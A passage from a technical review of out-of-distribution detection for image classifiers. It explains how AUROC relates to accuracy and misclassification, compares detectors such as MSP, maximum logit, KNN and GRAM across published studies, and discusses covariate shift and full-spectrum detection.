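| Model A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.856 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, and its correct answers are just as easy to tell from new classes. Its AUROC is lower because its mistakes score closer to the new-class images. An engineer who wants a person to check doubtful answers might prefer this, even though it lowers AUROC. *OpenAUC* (2022) proposes using only the term $a \cdot A_{\text{right}}$, which counts a known-class image only if its label is right. By that measure, Model A leads 0.72 to 0.63.

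*One Model, Many Behaviors* shows the same trade-off in its measurements of both parts of AUROC, averaged over 56 ResNet-50 networks and four groups of OOD images. GRAM, one of the detectors, measures how features at several layers vary together and compares the results with the range seen in training.

| Detection score | $A_{\text{right}}$ | $A_{\text{wrong}}$ | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
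| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The last column is the AUROC for failure detection on known classes alone. Of the three methods, MSP is the best both at separating new classes from correctly classified images and at finding mistakes. GRAM gives mistakes and correct answers similar scores, so it can't find mistakes, but it also doesn't confuse mistakes with new classes.

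KNN's overall AUROC was 87.93%, which fits the identity if accuracy is 76.8%. This is close to the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%. The match can only be approximate because the identity holds for each network separately and these figures are averages. At 76.8% accuracy, the identity gives an overall AUROC of about 85.4% for MSP and 89.7% for GRAM, so MSP has the lowest of the three despite having the highest $A_{\text{right}}$. If both parts stayed fixed, MSP would overtake GRAM only at an accuracy above about 95%.

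Mistakes can be even harder to tell from new classes than these averages suggest. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on each of 396 classifiers, most of them trained on partly wrong labels. The median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ for MSP was about 50%, and only four detectors reached a median of 60%. All four use features, and three measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images or from the pattern they form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) also found that every detector it tested with CIFAR-10 as the known classes separated new classes from right answers much better than from mistakes.

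A detector can therefore improve its AUROC without getting better at recognising new classes. Yang and colleagues compared MSP with the maximum logit on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, averaging over 13 networks. The maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC for new classes, 80.5% against 79.8%. But when they also counted misclassified ImageNet images as images to flag, MSP led by 86.9% to 84.1%. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The maximum logit had the higher AUROC for new classes because it ranked misclassified images higher, which makes it worse at catching mistakes.

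We can also use the identity to test an explanation for a low AUROC. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, RRL reached 95.9% accuracy, but its AUROC for near-OOD images was only 54.2% with the energy score. PSSCL, another method, reached 96.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 91.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 37-point gap in AUROC is unlikely to be due to chance.

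Mao and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to mistakes that the classifier is uncertain about, which score like new classes. That can't be the main cause for RRL in this test, because only 4.1% of its answers were wrong. Whatever those answers scored, $A_{\text{right}}$ must lie between 52.2% and 56.5%, so RRL's scores barely separated the images it classified correctly from new classes.

### Four outcomes under covariate shift

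Under covariate shift, a tester can measure accuracy on the shifted images and also compute an AUROC for flagging shifted images while accepting clean ones. Accuracy may hold or fall whether the AUROC is high or near chance.

The last column of the table shows how a tester could produce each outcome by using the two alterations from the start of this section on the logits of the shifted images. The starting point is a network that treats shifted images just like clean ones.

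| Accuracy on shifted images | AUROC, clean against shifted | Meaning in use | Change to the shifted images' logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | About 50% | Harmless shift: the labels stay reliable and the detector raises no extra alarms | None |
| Held | High | Needless alarm: the detector flags images that the classifier still labels well | Multiply by a small constant |
| Lost | High | Failure with a warning: the labels are unreliable, but the detector notices the change | Reorder the classes and multiply by a small constant |
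| Lost | About 50% | Silent failure: the labels are unreliable and the detector accepts them as usual | Reorder the classes |

Suppose 1,000 shifted images arrive at a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of clean images and whose scores are unrelated to whether the classifier is correct. In a silent failure, accuracy might fall to 50% while the distribution of scores stays the same. The detector would accept about 950 images, of which about 475 would be misclassified. In a needless alarm, accuracy might stay at 80% while the detector flags 600 images. About 480 of those would be classified correctly, so a person would check them unnecessarily.

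Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier's failure came with a warning. In Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% on the new hospital, and whether there was a warning depends on whether the detection scores fell too. AUROC should be read alongside accuracy because the detection scores may flag images that the classifier still labels correctly.

A detector with an AUROC near 50% can still be useful. Suppose half the shifted images score above every clean image and the other half score below every clean image. The AUROC is then exactly 50%. But if the classifier labels the high-scoring half correctly and the low-scoring half wrongly, a threshold between the two halves catches every mistake among the shifted images. To detect this, the tester has to compare the scores of correctly and wrongly classified images within the shifted set.

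For the same reason, a higher AUROC isn't always better. If $b$ is the accuracy on shifted images, the AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = b \cdot A_{\text{clean/right}} + (1-b) \cdot A_{\text{clean/wrong}}$$

The first part compares clean images with the shifted images that the classifier labels correctly, and the second compares them with the shifted images that it labels wrongly. If the goal is only to catch wrong labels, correctly labelled shifted images should score like clean ones, so that $A_{\text{clean/right}}$ is 50%, and wrongly labelled ones should score below every clean image, so that $A_{\text{clean/wrong}}$ is 100%. With an accuracy of 60% on the shifted images, the AUROC would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100%, or 70%. A detector with an AUROC of 100% would also flag the correctly labelled shifted images.

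If the AUROC is far below 50%, the shifted images tend to score higher than the clean ones. If the classifier is also less accurate on the shifted images, this is worse than an AUROC near 50%, because the detector accepts these unreliable images more readily than clean ones.

### How the choice of k matters

Confusion between similar classes lowers MSP but doesn't necessarily lower top-5 accuracy. Suppose a network gives five dog breeds probabilities of 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.13, and the third breed is the true one. The prediction is wrong under top-1 and correct under top-5. The image's MSP is only 0.24, so a new-class image whose top five probabilities are 0.30, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 ranks above it. Many such images would give a network a high top-5 accuracy and a poor AUROC.

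The five highest probabilities sum to 0.96 for the dog and 0.50 for the new-class image, which puts them in the right order. If the probabilities are accurate, this sum is the chance that the top-5 prediction is correct, just as MSP is the chance that the top-1 prediction is correct. Like MSP, it only compares known classes with one another, so it could still be high for a new breed of dog.

Changing k doesn't change the AUROC of MSP, only how the identity divides it. Consider a network with these invented results:

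| Rank of the true class | Share of known-class images | AUROC against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 91% |
| Second to fifth | 17% | 70% |
| Sixth or lower | 7% | 62% |

The overall AUROC is 85.4% whether a right answer is defined by top-1 or top-5. Under top-1, accuracy is 76%, $A_{\text{right}}$ is 91%, and the AUROC for wrong answers is 67.7%. Under top-5, accuracy is 93%, $A_{\text{right}}$ is 87.2%, and the AUROC for wrong answers is 62%. Values of $A_{\text{right}}$ are therefore not comparable between studies that define a right answer differently.

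The effect of reordering the classes also depends on k. If an engineer swaps only the names "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees", the dog photograph's MSP remains 0.885, but its top-1 label is wrong. Top-5 still counts the image as correct, because the true class now has the probability of 0.005 that belonged to Great Pyrenees, which is the fifth highest.

The chance level of top-k accuracy depends on the number of classes, but the chance level of AUROC does not. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, random guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 50%, so a high top-5 score means little. When k equals the number of classes, every network scores 100%, even one with its class names in the wrong order.

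The number of classes also affects MSP. Deleting the logits of classes that are absent from the test set can never lower top-k accuracy, but it can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose a known-class image has a probability of 0.6 for its true class and 0.4 spread over other classes that the tester keeps. A new-class image has 0.3 for one kept class, 0.1 for the other kept classes and 0.6 spread evenly over several deleted classes. Before the deletion, the known-class image ranks higher, with an MSP of 0.6 against 0.3. Afterwards, its MSP is still 0.6, but the new-class image's MSP rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so the new-class image ranks higher.

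## Whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes

More accurate classifiers might also tend to have higher AUROC, even though the two metrics can disagree in principle. If so, an engineer can get a better detector of unknown classes just by training a more accurate classifier.

### The case for accuracy

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes, first on small datasets and then on ImageNet. Open-set recognition means classifying images from known classes and flagging images from new ones. For the small datasets, they trained a lightweight network on some of the classes and treated the others as new. With CIFAR-10, for example, six classes were known and four were new. They used three training methods and five different splits of the classes. Top-1 accuracy and AUROC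 had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Some of that correlation probably comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. In earlier published results, MSP had an AUROC of 97.8% on handwritten digits and 57.7% on TinyImageNet, where 20 classes were known and 180 were new. Digits are also easier to classify, so a line through both datasets would slope upwards even if accuracy made no difference to AUROC within either one.

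The ImageNet test avoids this problem because every network has the same 1,000 known classes. Vaze and colleagues chose two sets of 1,000 new classes from the larger ImageNet collection, one close to the known classes in the WordNet tree and one further away. They compared several families of networks, including ResNets and a vision transformer, and then looked at the ResNets alone.

| Networks compared | Correlation, hard new classes | Correlation, easy new classes |
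|---|---|---|
| Several families | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNets only | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also changed the training to see whether detection would improve. Longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the right class, raised the AUROC of MSP on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the original AUROC was barely better than chance.

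Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when the probabilities are calibrated. A network that makes fewer test errors should be closer to that ideal, so its low probabilities should be a better sign of an unknown class. The last step is doubtful because calibration concerns only images of known classes. A perfectly calibrated network can still be confident about a new class, like the earlier classifier that mistook unknown shapes at night for a known animal.

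The largest comparison covers 525 ImageNet classifiers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, built a separate test for each one, using MSP as the score:

1. They computed the classifier's average MSP on 150 images of each new class. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
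3. They picked 11 groups, from the easiest to the hardest, and measured AUROC on 50 other images of each class.

They designed the test this way because an earlier set, ImageNet-O, contained images chosen to fool a ResNet-50 that used MSP, and the ResNet-50 came last of the 525 classifiers on that set. On the new tests, more accurate classifiers tended to detect new classes better, though every classifier was close to chance on its hardest group. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, consistently helped.

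The tailored tests use different new classes for different classifiers, although Galil and colleagues argue that the results remain comparable. A bigger concern is that a model may have seen the new classes during pretraining. Vaze and colleagues note that their vision transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, but had already trained on the new classes. The vision transformer that led at every level of difficulty in the larger comparison may have trained on them too, since that comparison also took its new classes from ImageNet-21K.

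Using MSP as the detection score may also strengthen the link between accuracy and AUROC. MSP separates unknown classes from correctly classified images better than from misclassified ones, so its AUROC rises as the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if neither group becomes easier to separate from the unknown classes.

### A reversal on larger datasets

Three years later, Wang and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2021 study, reported that accuracy and detection rose together on small datasets but moved in opposite directions on large ones. They compared ordinary training with outlier exposure and with ARPL+CS, which trains on generated features that stand in for unknown classes. The table shows accuracy, then the AUROC of MSP, for some of their small-scale tests.

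| Test | Ordinary training | ARPL+CS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against six other datasets | 95.45%, 93.41% | 91.02%, 93.07% | 94.16%, 98.57% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four | 97.13%, 91.78% | 96.96%, 92.53% | 97.80%, 96.29% |
| TinyImageNet, known against new classes | 83.40%, 79.82% | 86.91%, 82.80% | 83.40%, 78.67% |

In the last two rows, the most accurate method also has the highest AUROC. In the first row, outlier exposure detects unknown classes much better than ordinary training, although its classification accuracy is lower. Its extra training images resembled the images it had to flag, which would improve detection whether or not accuracy changed.

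The reversal on large datasets was observed across a similarly small set of training methods, including outlier exposure with extra images that resembled the test images less closely. So it doesn't show that accuracy itself has a different effect on large datasets.

Wang and colleagues also tried Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%, but when the maximum logit was used to detect images from the six other datasets, the average AUROC fell from 94.38% to 86.57%. On the tests that split a dataset into known and new classes, the average AUROC hardly changed. Accuracy can therefore rise while detection gets worse on a small dataset too, depending on the training method and the unknown images used in the test.

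### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of the training method by comparing 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. One is the original baseline, 15 used adversarial training of different strengths, 22 used various kinds of augmentation, and seven learned features with self-supervised or contrastive methods. Another ten used modern recipes that combine several techniques, and one kept its spatial filters random.

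The researchers tested 21 detectors on every network, choosing any adjustable settings separately for each network. The eight OOD sets were the usual two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a collection of synthetic images. The researchers measured the link between accuracy and AUROC with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. The correlation is 1 if AUROC always rises with accuracy and −1 if AUROC always falls as accuracy rises.

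| Networks | Spearman's correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19% | 0.38 |
| At or above the baseline's accuracy | −0.082 |
| All 56 | 0.04 |

Detection therefore improves with accuracy at first and then declines slightly. Neither trend is visible in the overall figure of 0.04. The pattern is the same with FPR95, so it doesn't depend on using AUROC.

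Much of the initial rise comes from the adversarially trained networks. The strongest adversarial training reduces accuracy to 54.55% and average AUROC to 70.62%, while the weakest versions stay close to the baseline on both. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. Spearman's correlation between these averages and accuracy is about 0.96 for the 15 adversarially trained networks, but about 0.29 for the other 14 networks below the baseline. The rise mostly reflects the harm that stronger adversarial training does to both accuracy and detection, so it need not mean that higher accuracy improves detection.

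The correlation of −0.082 above the baseline is too weak to show that higher accuracy harms detection. It is weak partly because it mixes results from different detectors and OOD sets, which vary for many reasons unrelated to accuracy. Using each network's average AUROC gives a correlation of about −0.58 for the 27 networks at or above the baseline, so the most accurate networks in this collection tend to be worse detectors.

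But the decline depends on the training recipe. Two closely related modern recipes, A1 and A1h, have nearly the same accuracy (80.14% and 80.15%) but average AUROCs of 84.65% and 75.69%. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image changes, has an accuracy of 77.52% and an AUROC of 89.54%, both slightly above the baseline. Recipe A3 has almost the same accuracy, 77.45%, but an AUROC of only 79.07%. The study found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the augmentation, self-supervised and modern-recipe groups. Its results are stronger evidence that accuracy stops predicting detection than that raising accuracy makes detection worse.

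Calibration doesn't predict detection well either. In the study, expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, had a correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, again mostly because of adversarial training. Recipe D is well calibrated, with an error of 2.97%, but its average AUROC is 83.47%, well below the baseline's 89.07%. Vaze and colleagues' explanation therefore fails for some modern networks.

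### What explains the differences in AUROC

The researchers also used an analysis of variance to divide the differences among results into shares linked to the network, the detector and the OOD category (near, far, extreme or synthetic).

| Source of variation | Share of AUROC variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
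| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one network and 70% on a second, while detector B has 70% on the first and 90% on the second. Each detector and each network averages 80%, so the averages don't show that A works better on the first network and B on the second.

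A network's accuracy is the same whichever detector an engineer adds. Even if accuracy explained every difference between the networks' averages, it could account for only 9.69% of the variance, equivalent to a linear correlation of about 0.31. The pooled correlations in this study are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.88 found by Vaze and colleagues, who used one detector and plotted one result per network for each set of new classes.

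When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, the interaction's share rose to about a third. Near-OOD images are hard for every combination of network and detector, which had hidden some of the differences between combinations. An engineer choosing a detector therefore needs to test it on the network it will be used with.

### How training recipes weaken detectors

To see why some recipes harm detection, the researchers examined four of the networks. One used Mixup, and another used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. One used TorchVision 2, PyTorch's newer recipe, which combines both methods with label smoothing and other changes. The FPR95s below are for iNaturalist's plants. They probably follow OpenOOD's convention, in which FPR95 is the share of ordinary images flagged when a detector catches 95% of the plants. "Feature spread" is the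 total variance of the features, relative to TorchVision 2.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Feature spread | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 4.20 | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% | 2.39 | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 1.34 | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 1.00 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

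With each step down the table, accuracy rises, features become more tightly packed and detection gets worse. The proposed explanation is that the training labels discourage large logits. If a training image is 70% dog and 30% cat, the best prediction gives dog a probability of 0.7, so training is less likely to produce one very large logit. Label smoothing also discourages large logits. The maximum logits then fall in a narrower range, and those for known and new classes overlap more.

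A narrower range alone would not reduce AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Detection gets worse only if images from known classes outscore images from new ones less often, as the growing overlap suggests. ReAct also relies on new classes producing unusually large activations, which it clips. As the recipes change that pattern, clipping becomes less useful.

Detectors that depend less on the size of activations lose less AUROC on networks other than the baseline. GRAM's average AUROC across all 56 networks is only 1.74 points below its AUROC on the baseline. ReAct and SCALE achieve some of their highest AUROCs on the baseline, the kind of network on which researchers usually develop detectors, but do markedly worse on more accurate networks. A training recipe's effect can also depend on how it uses mixed images. RegMixup, which adds Mixup images to ordinary training images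 instead of replacing them, has an average AUROC of 88.14%, close to the baseline's.

The comparison of four networks supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. TorchVision 2 changes several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Its features are "compressed" in the sense that they have the smallest spread, but by the study's measure, they vary in about twice as many effective dimensions as the baseline's.

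### How differences in architecture can create a correlation

The strong correlation among ResNets and the weak one in the 2026 study can both be correct, because the ResNets compared by Vaze and colleagues differ mainly in size, while those in *One Model, Many Behaviors* differ only in training. A larger network may learn features that help both classification and detection. A modern training recipe can improve classification while weakening the signal a detector uses.

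An invented example shows how mixing architectures can hide the effect of training:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain | 70% | 80% |
| Small | Modern | 73% | 77% |
| Large | Plain | 80% | 88% |
| Large | Modern | 83% | 85% |

For both network sizes, modern training raises accuracy by 3 points and lowers AUROC by 3 points. Accuracy and AUROC still have a correlation of about 0.80 across all four networks, because the larger network is better on both measures. A study of hundreds of public classifiers could find a positive correlation for the same reason, and that correlation would not show how retraining one of them affects its AUROC.

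The earlier correlations are still useful for choosing among networks of different sizes with similar training. The 2026 results apply when an engineer keeps a ResNet-50 and changes its training, and may not apply equally to other architectures. The researchers also tested four vision transformers of the same size, trained only on ImageNet. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but these had higher accuracy and were no better at detecting unknown classes. Detectors that reshape activations again did badly.

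Replacing PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights with the newer ones makes the classifier more accurate without changing its architecture. But when ReAct is used with the classifier to flag unfamiliar plants, the switch raises the share of ordinary images it flags from about one in six to nearly nine in ten.

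## Whether a detector should flag a known class in an unusual image

In use, a detector receives blurred or badly lit photos and drawings of known classes, as well as images of new classes. Researchers disagree about whether it should flag these unusual images of known classes. The choice affects the reported AUROC because it determines which test images the detector should accept.

### Three positions

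Some researchers want a detector to flag every shifted image. Averly and Chao trace this position to Generalized ODIN, a detection method from 2020. Flagging every shifted image is cautious, because classifiers often lose much of their accuracy on such images. A hospital might also want to know when its scanner's images have changed, before anyone has measured the effect on accuracy. If the label includes style as well as class, a sketched dog is as new to a classifier trained on photographs as an unknown animal is.

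Jaeger and colleagues object that the line between ordinary and shifted images is subjective, because every new photograph differs a little from the training images. A test that expects a detector to flag shifted images also rewards it for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

Supporters of full-spectrum detection want the detector to flag new classes and accept known ones, however unusual the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. If the system withholds its answer for every flagged image, flagging the dog also wastes any ability the classifier has to label blurred dogs correctly. But the classifier may mislabel most of the shifted images, and the detector is supposed to accept them anyway.

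In failure detection, the detector should flag whatever its classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao call their version "model-specific". The detector should accept a sketch that the classifier names correctly and flag one that it doesn't. It should always flag new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them. Jaeger and colleagues favour the same goal because the stated aim of most detection papers is to prevent wrong answers, but their experiments test something else.

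One problem with failure detection is that two classifiers make different mistakes, so their detectors face different tests. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes, and a detector separates them from right answers with an AUROC of 80%. If retraining adds 100 mistakes that are trivially easy to spot and leaves the other scores unchanged, the AUROC rises to 90% even though the classifier has got worse. Failure detection also groups images of new classes with misclassified images of known classes, which an engineer may want to keep apart. Yang and colleagues point out that finding new classes is useful for collecting training data. A folder of supposedly new species is less useful if half of its images show misclassified huskies.

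### One blurred dog

Suppose a detector scores three pictures by MSP. A sharp photograph of a Samoyed scores 0.90, a blurred one scores 0.60, and a picture of an elephant seal, which is a new class, scores 0.70. The classifier labels the sharp photograph correctly. It could label the blurred one either a Samoyed or an Arctic fox, with an MSP of 0.60 in both cases.

| Position | AUROC if the blurred dog's label is right | AUROC if it is wrong |
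|---|---|---|
| Flag every shift | 100% | 100% |
| Accept known classes | 50% | 50% |
| Flag errors | 50% | 100% |

Under the first position, the sharp dog should outrank both other pictures, and it does. Under the second, both dogs should outrank the seal, but the blurred one does not. Failure detection accepts a known class in an unusual image if the classifier labels it correctly and flags it otherwise. Averly and Chao make the same point more generally. Flagging every shifted image amounts to assuming that the classifier mislabels all of them, and accepting every known class amounts to assuming that it labels them all correctly.

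### What the two extremes cost

Real classifiers fall between those assumptions. Averly and Chao set an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how many shifted images passed. The table gives their results for renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch).

| Network | Renditions labelled correctly | Renditions accepted | Sketches labelled correctly | Sketches accepted |
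|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 24.1% | 65.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% |

The ResNet-50 mislabels 63.8% of the renditions, and accepting them all would let all of those errors through. An MSP threshold rejects only some of them. Even if every correctly labelled rendition passed the threshold, another 35.4% of the renditions would pass with a wrong label.

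If the goal is to flag every shift, the larger CLIP model is the worst of the three. It flags 3.9% of renditions, compared with 5% of ordinary photographs. But it labels nearly 90% of renditions correctly, so flagging more of them would mostly discard correct answers.

Averly and Chao report that classifiers with higher accuracy on shifted images also make it easier to pick out the images they label correctly. Their measure partly guarantees this. It is an F1 score with the correctly labelled images as positives, so even a detector that accepts every image scores $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. On renditions, that score is 53% for the ResNet-50 and 93% for the larger CLIP model.

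Averly and Chao's advice on thresholds is better supported. They set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ordinary images, rather than the usual 95% of all ordinary images, including misclassified ones. Correctly classified images tend to score higher, so the threshold rises and the detector flags more new-class images. With a ResNet-50, all five detectors they tried improved on new classes. MSP improved the most and caught up with the others. The higher threshold also flags more ordinary images, but most of the additional ones are misclassified.

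### Renditions and sketches against new classes

Yang and colleagues tested full-spectrum detection and failure detection on the same images and scores. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The images of new classes came from ImageNet-OOD, their hand-checked dataset. In the "new classes" columns, a detector should flag only these and accept every image of a known class, while in the "errors" columns it should also flag the known-class images that the network misclassified. Maximum cosine is a variant of the maximum logit.

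| Detection score | Photographs, new classes | Renditions, new classes | Renditions, errors | Sketches, new classes | Sketches, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 40.4% | 68.9% | 41.0% | 72.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 66.4% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 80.7% | 36.3% | 71.5% | 38.0% | 72.6% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 46.2% | 71.7% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
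| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 67.1% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% | 30.7% | 51.0% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 36.9% | 52.7% | 26.3% | 47.2% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 36.9% | 55.9% |

When the images to accept are renditions or sketches, every detector has an AUROC below 50%. This means the detector usually scores a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a drawing of a known one. AUROCs are slightly higher for corrupted images from ImageNet-C, ranging from 39.7% for KNN to 55.5% for MSP.

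Changing the rule raises MSP's AUROC on renditions from 48.0% to 76.1%, even though the scores stay the same. The classifiers mislabel many of the renditions, and a low score for a mislabelled image counts against the detector under the first rule but in its favour under the second.

This might suggest that the detectors flag only the shifted images that the classifier gets wrong, in which case full-spectrum detection would penalise them for catching the classifier's mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested this by setting each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counting how many correctly classified images the detector also flagged.

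| Detection score | Correct photographs flagged | Correct corrupted images flagged | Correct renditions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The detectors also flag many shifted images that the classifier labels correctly. KNN flags correctly labelled renditions more often than it flags new classes. MSP flags the fewest correctly labelled images, but it still flags over half of the correctly labelled corrupted images.

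### Why maximum logit finds new classes but misses errors

As noted earlier, the maximum logit narrowly beats MSP at finding new classes but loses to it when misclassified photographs also count as images to flag. Yang and colleagues compared the three groups of images in pairs:

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | New classes | 86.9% | 86.3% |
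| Wrong answers | New classes | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | 86.4% | 77.7% |

The new-class test combines the first two rows, and maximum logit scores higher than MSP on it because of the second row. The error test combines the first and third rows, and maximum logit trails MSP by 8.7 points on the third. ImageNet-OOD has nearly three times as many images as there are misclassified validation photographs, and weighting the first and third rows three to one gives 84.2% for maximum logit, close to the measured 84.1%. A test with more misclassified photographs and fewer new-class images would therefore widen MSP's lead.

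Maximum logit and MSP can disagree when two known classes compete. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a husky a logit of 12.1 for "malamute" and 12.0 for "husky", with every other class far behind. The maximum logit is high because the picture plainly shows a sled dog, but the MSP is only 0.52. An image of a new class whose two leading logits are 8 and 6 has a lower maximum logit but an MSP of 0.88. Maximum logit therefore ranks the husky above the new-class image, which is correct for judging whether the class is known, while MSP ranks it below, which is correct for judging whether to trust the label.

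### Failure detection across many shifts

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether MSP's advantage at finding errors extends to other kinds of shift. Their six datasets included corruptions, new hospitals and cameras, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. Their measure, AURC, is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. The table gives results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100.

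| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The specialised detectors perform best only on new classes, and not in every case. Across the six datasets, MSP was the best or close to the best on ordinary images and under every kind of covariate shift, either alone or averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Three methods built to estimate confidence did not beat these baselines on more complex datasets or under covariate shift.

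For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the known-class images that the classifier got wrong, so that a detector's skill at finding ordinary mistakes would not affect its result on new classes. The results in the last two rows therefore measure something slightly different from those in the first three.

They also found that rounding had made MSP perform worse. When one logit is far above the rest, the computer rounds the highest probability to exactly 1, so these images all tie. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the test images at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits cut that to 2% and raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.85% to 94.90%. When a paper reports that a newer score beats MSP on a vision transformer at 32 bits, part of the difference may come from rounding.

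### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues built a full-spectrum version of their ImageNet benchmark by adding shifted images to the set a detector should accept: 10,000 from ImageNet-C and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. They kept the same unknown classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. Among detectors, GradNorm uses the network's gradients, SHE compares an image's features with stored training features, and MOS trains the network to sort images into broad groups before choosing a class.

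| Method | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% |

MSP leads this group on the standard test, but MOS leads on the full-spectrum test. The full-spectrum averages are also higher than the AUROCs on shifted images alone. The detector should accept 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images in this test, and the overall AUROC is the average for the two sets, weighted by size. MSP's average of 60.79% therefore implies an AUROC of about 47% on the shifted images, close to what Yang and colleagues measured on renditions and sketches. The same calculation gives about 60% for MOS.

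In exchange, MOS has lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, 72.81% compared with 76.18% for the standard ResNet-50. The size of the drop caused by shifted images also depends on which ones the benchmark includes. Renditions make up 30,000 of the 50,000 shifted images, and a benchmark made mostly of ImageNet-V2, whose pictures look like ordinary photographs, would probably show a much smaller drop.

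### Detecting the shift itself

A drawing of a known object could score low because it looks less like the training images overall, or because detectors react to style in particular. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues grouped the renditions by distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, as they had grouped the new-class images, and compared AUROCs between the two sets.

At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions more readily than new classes. For the energy score, the line fitted to the renditions starts about 9.5 points higher than the line fitted to the new classes. This shows that these three scores are sensitive to style beyond overall unfamiliarity, at least as far as the features used to measure distance capture unfamiliarity. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

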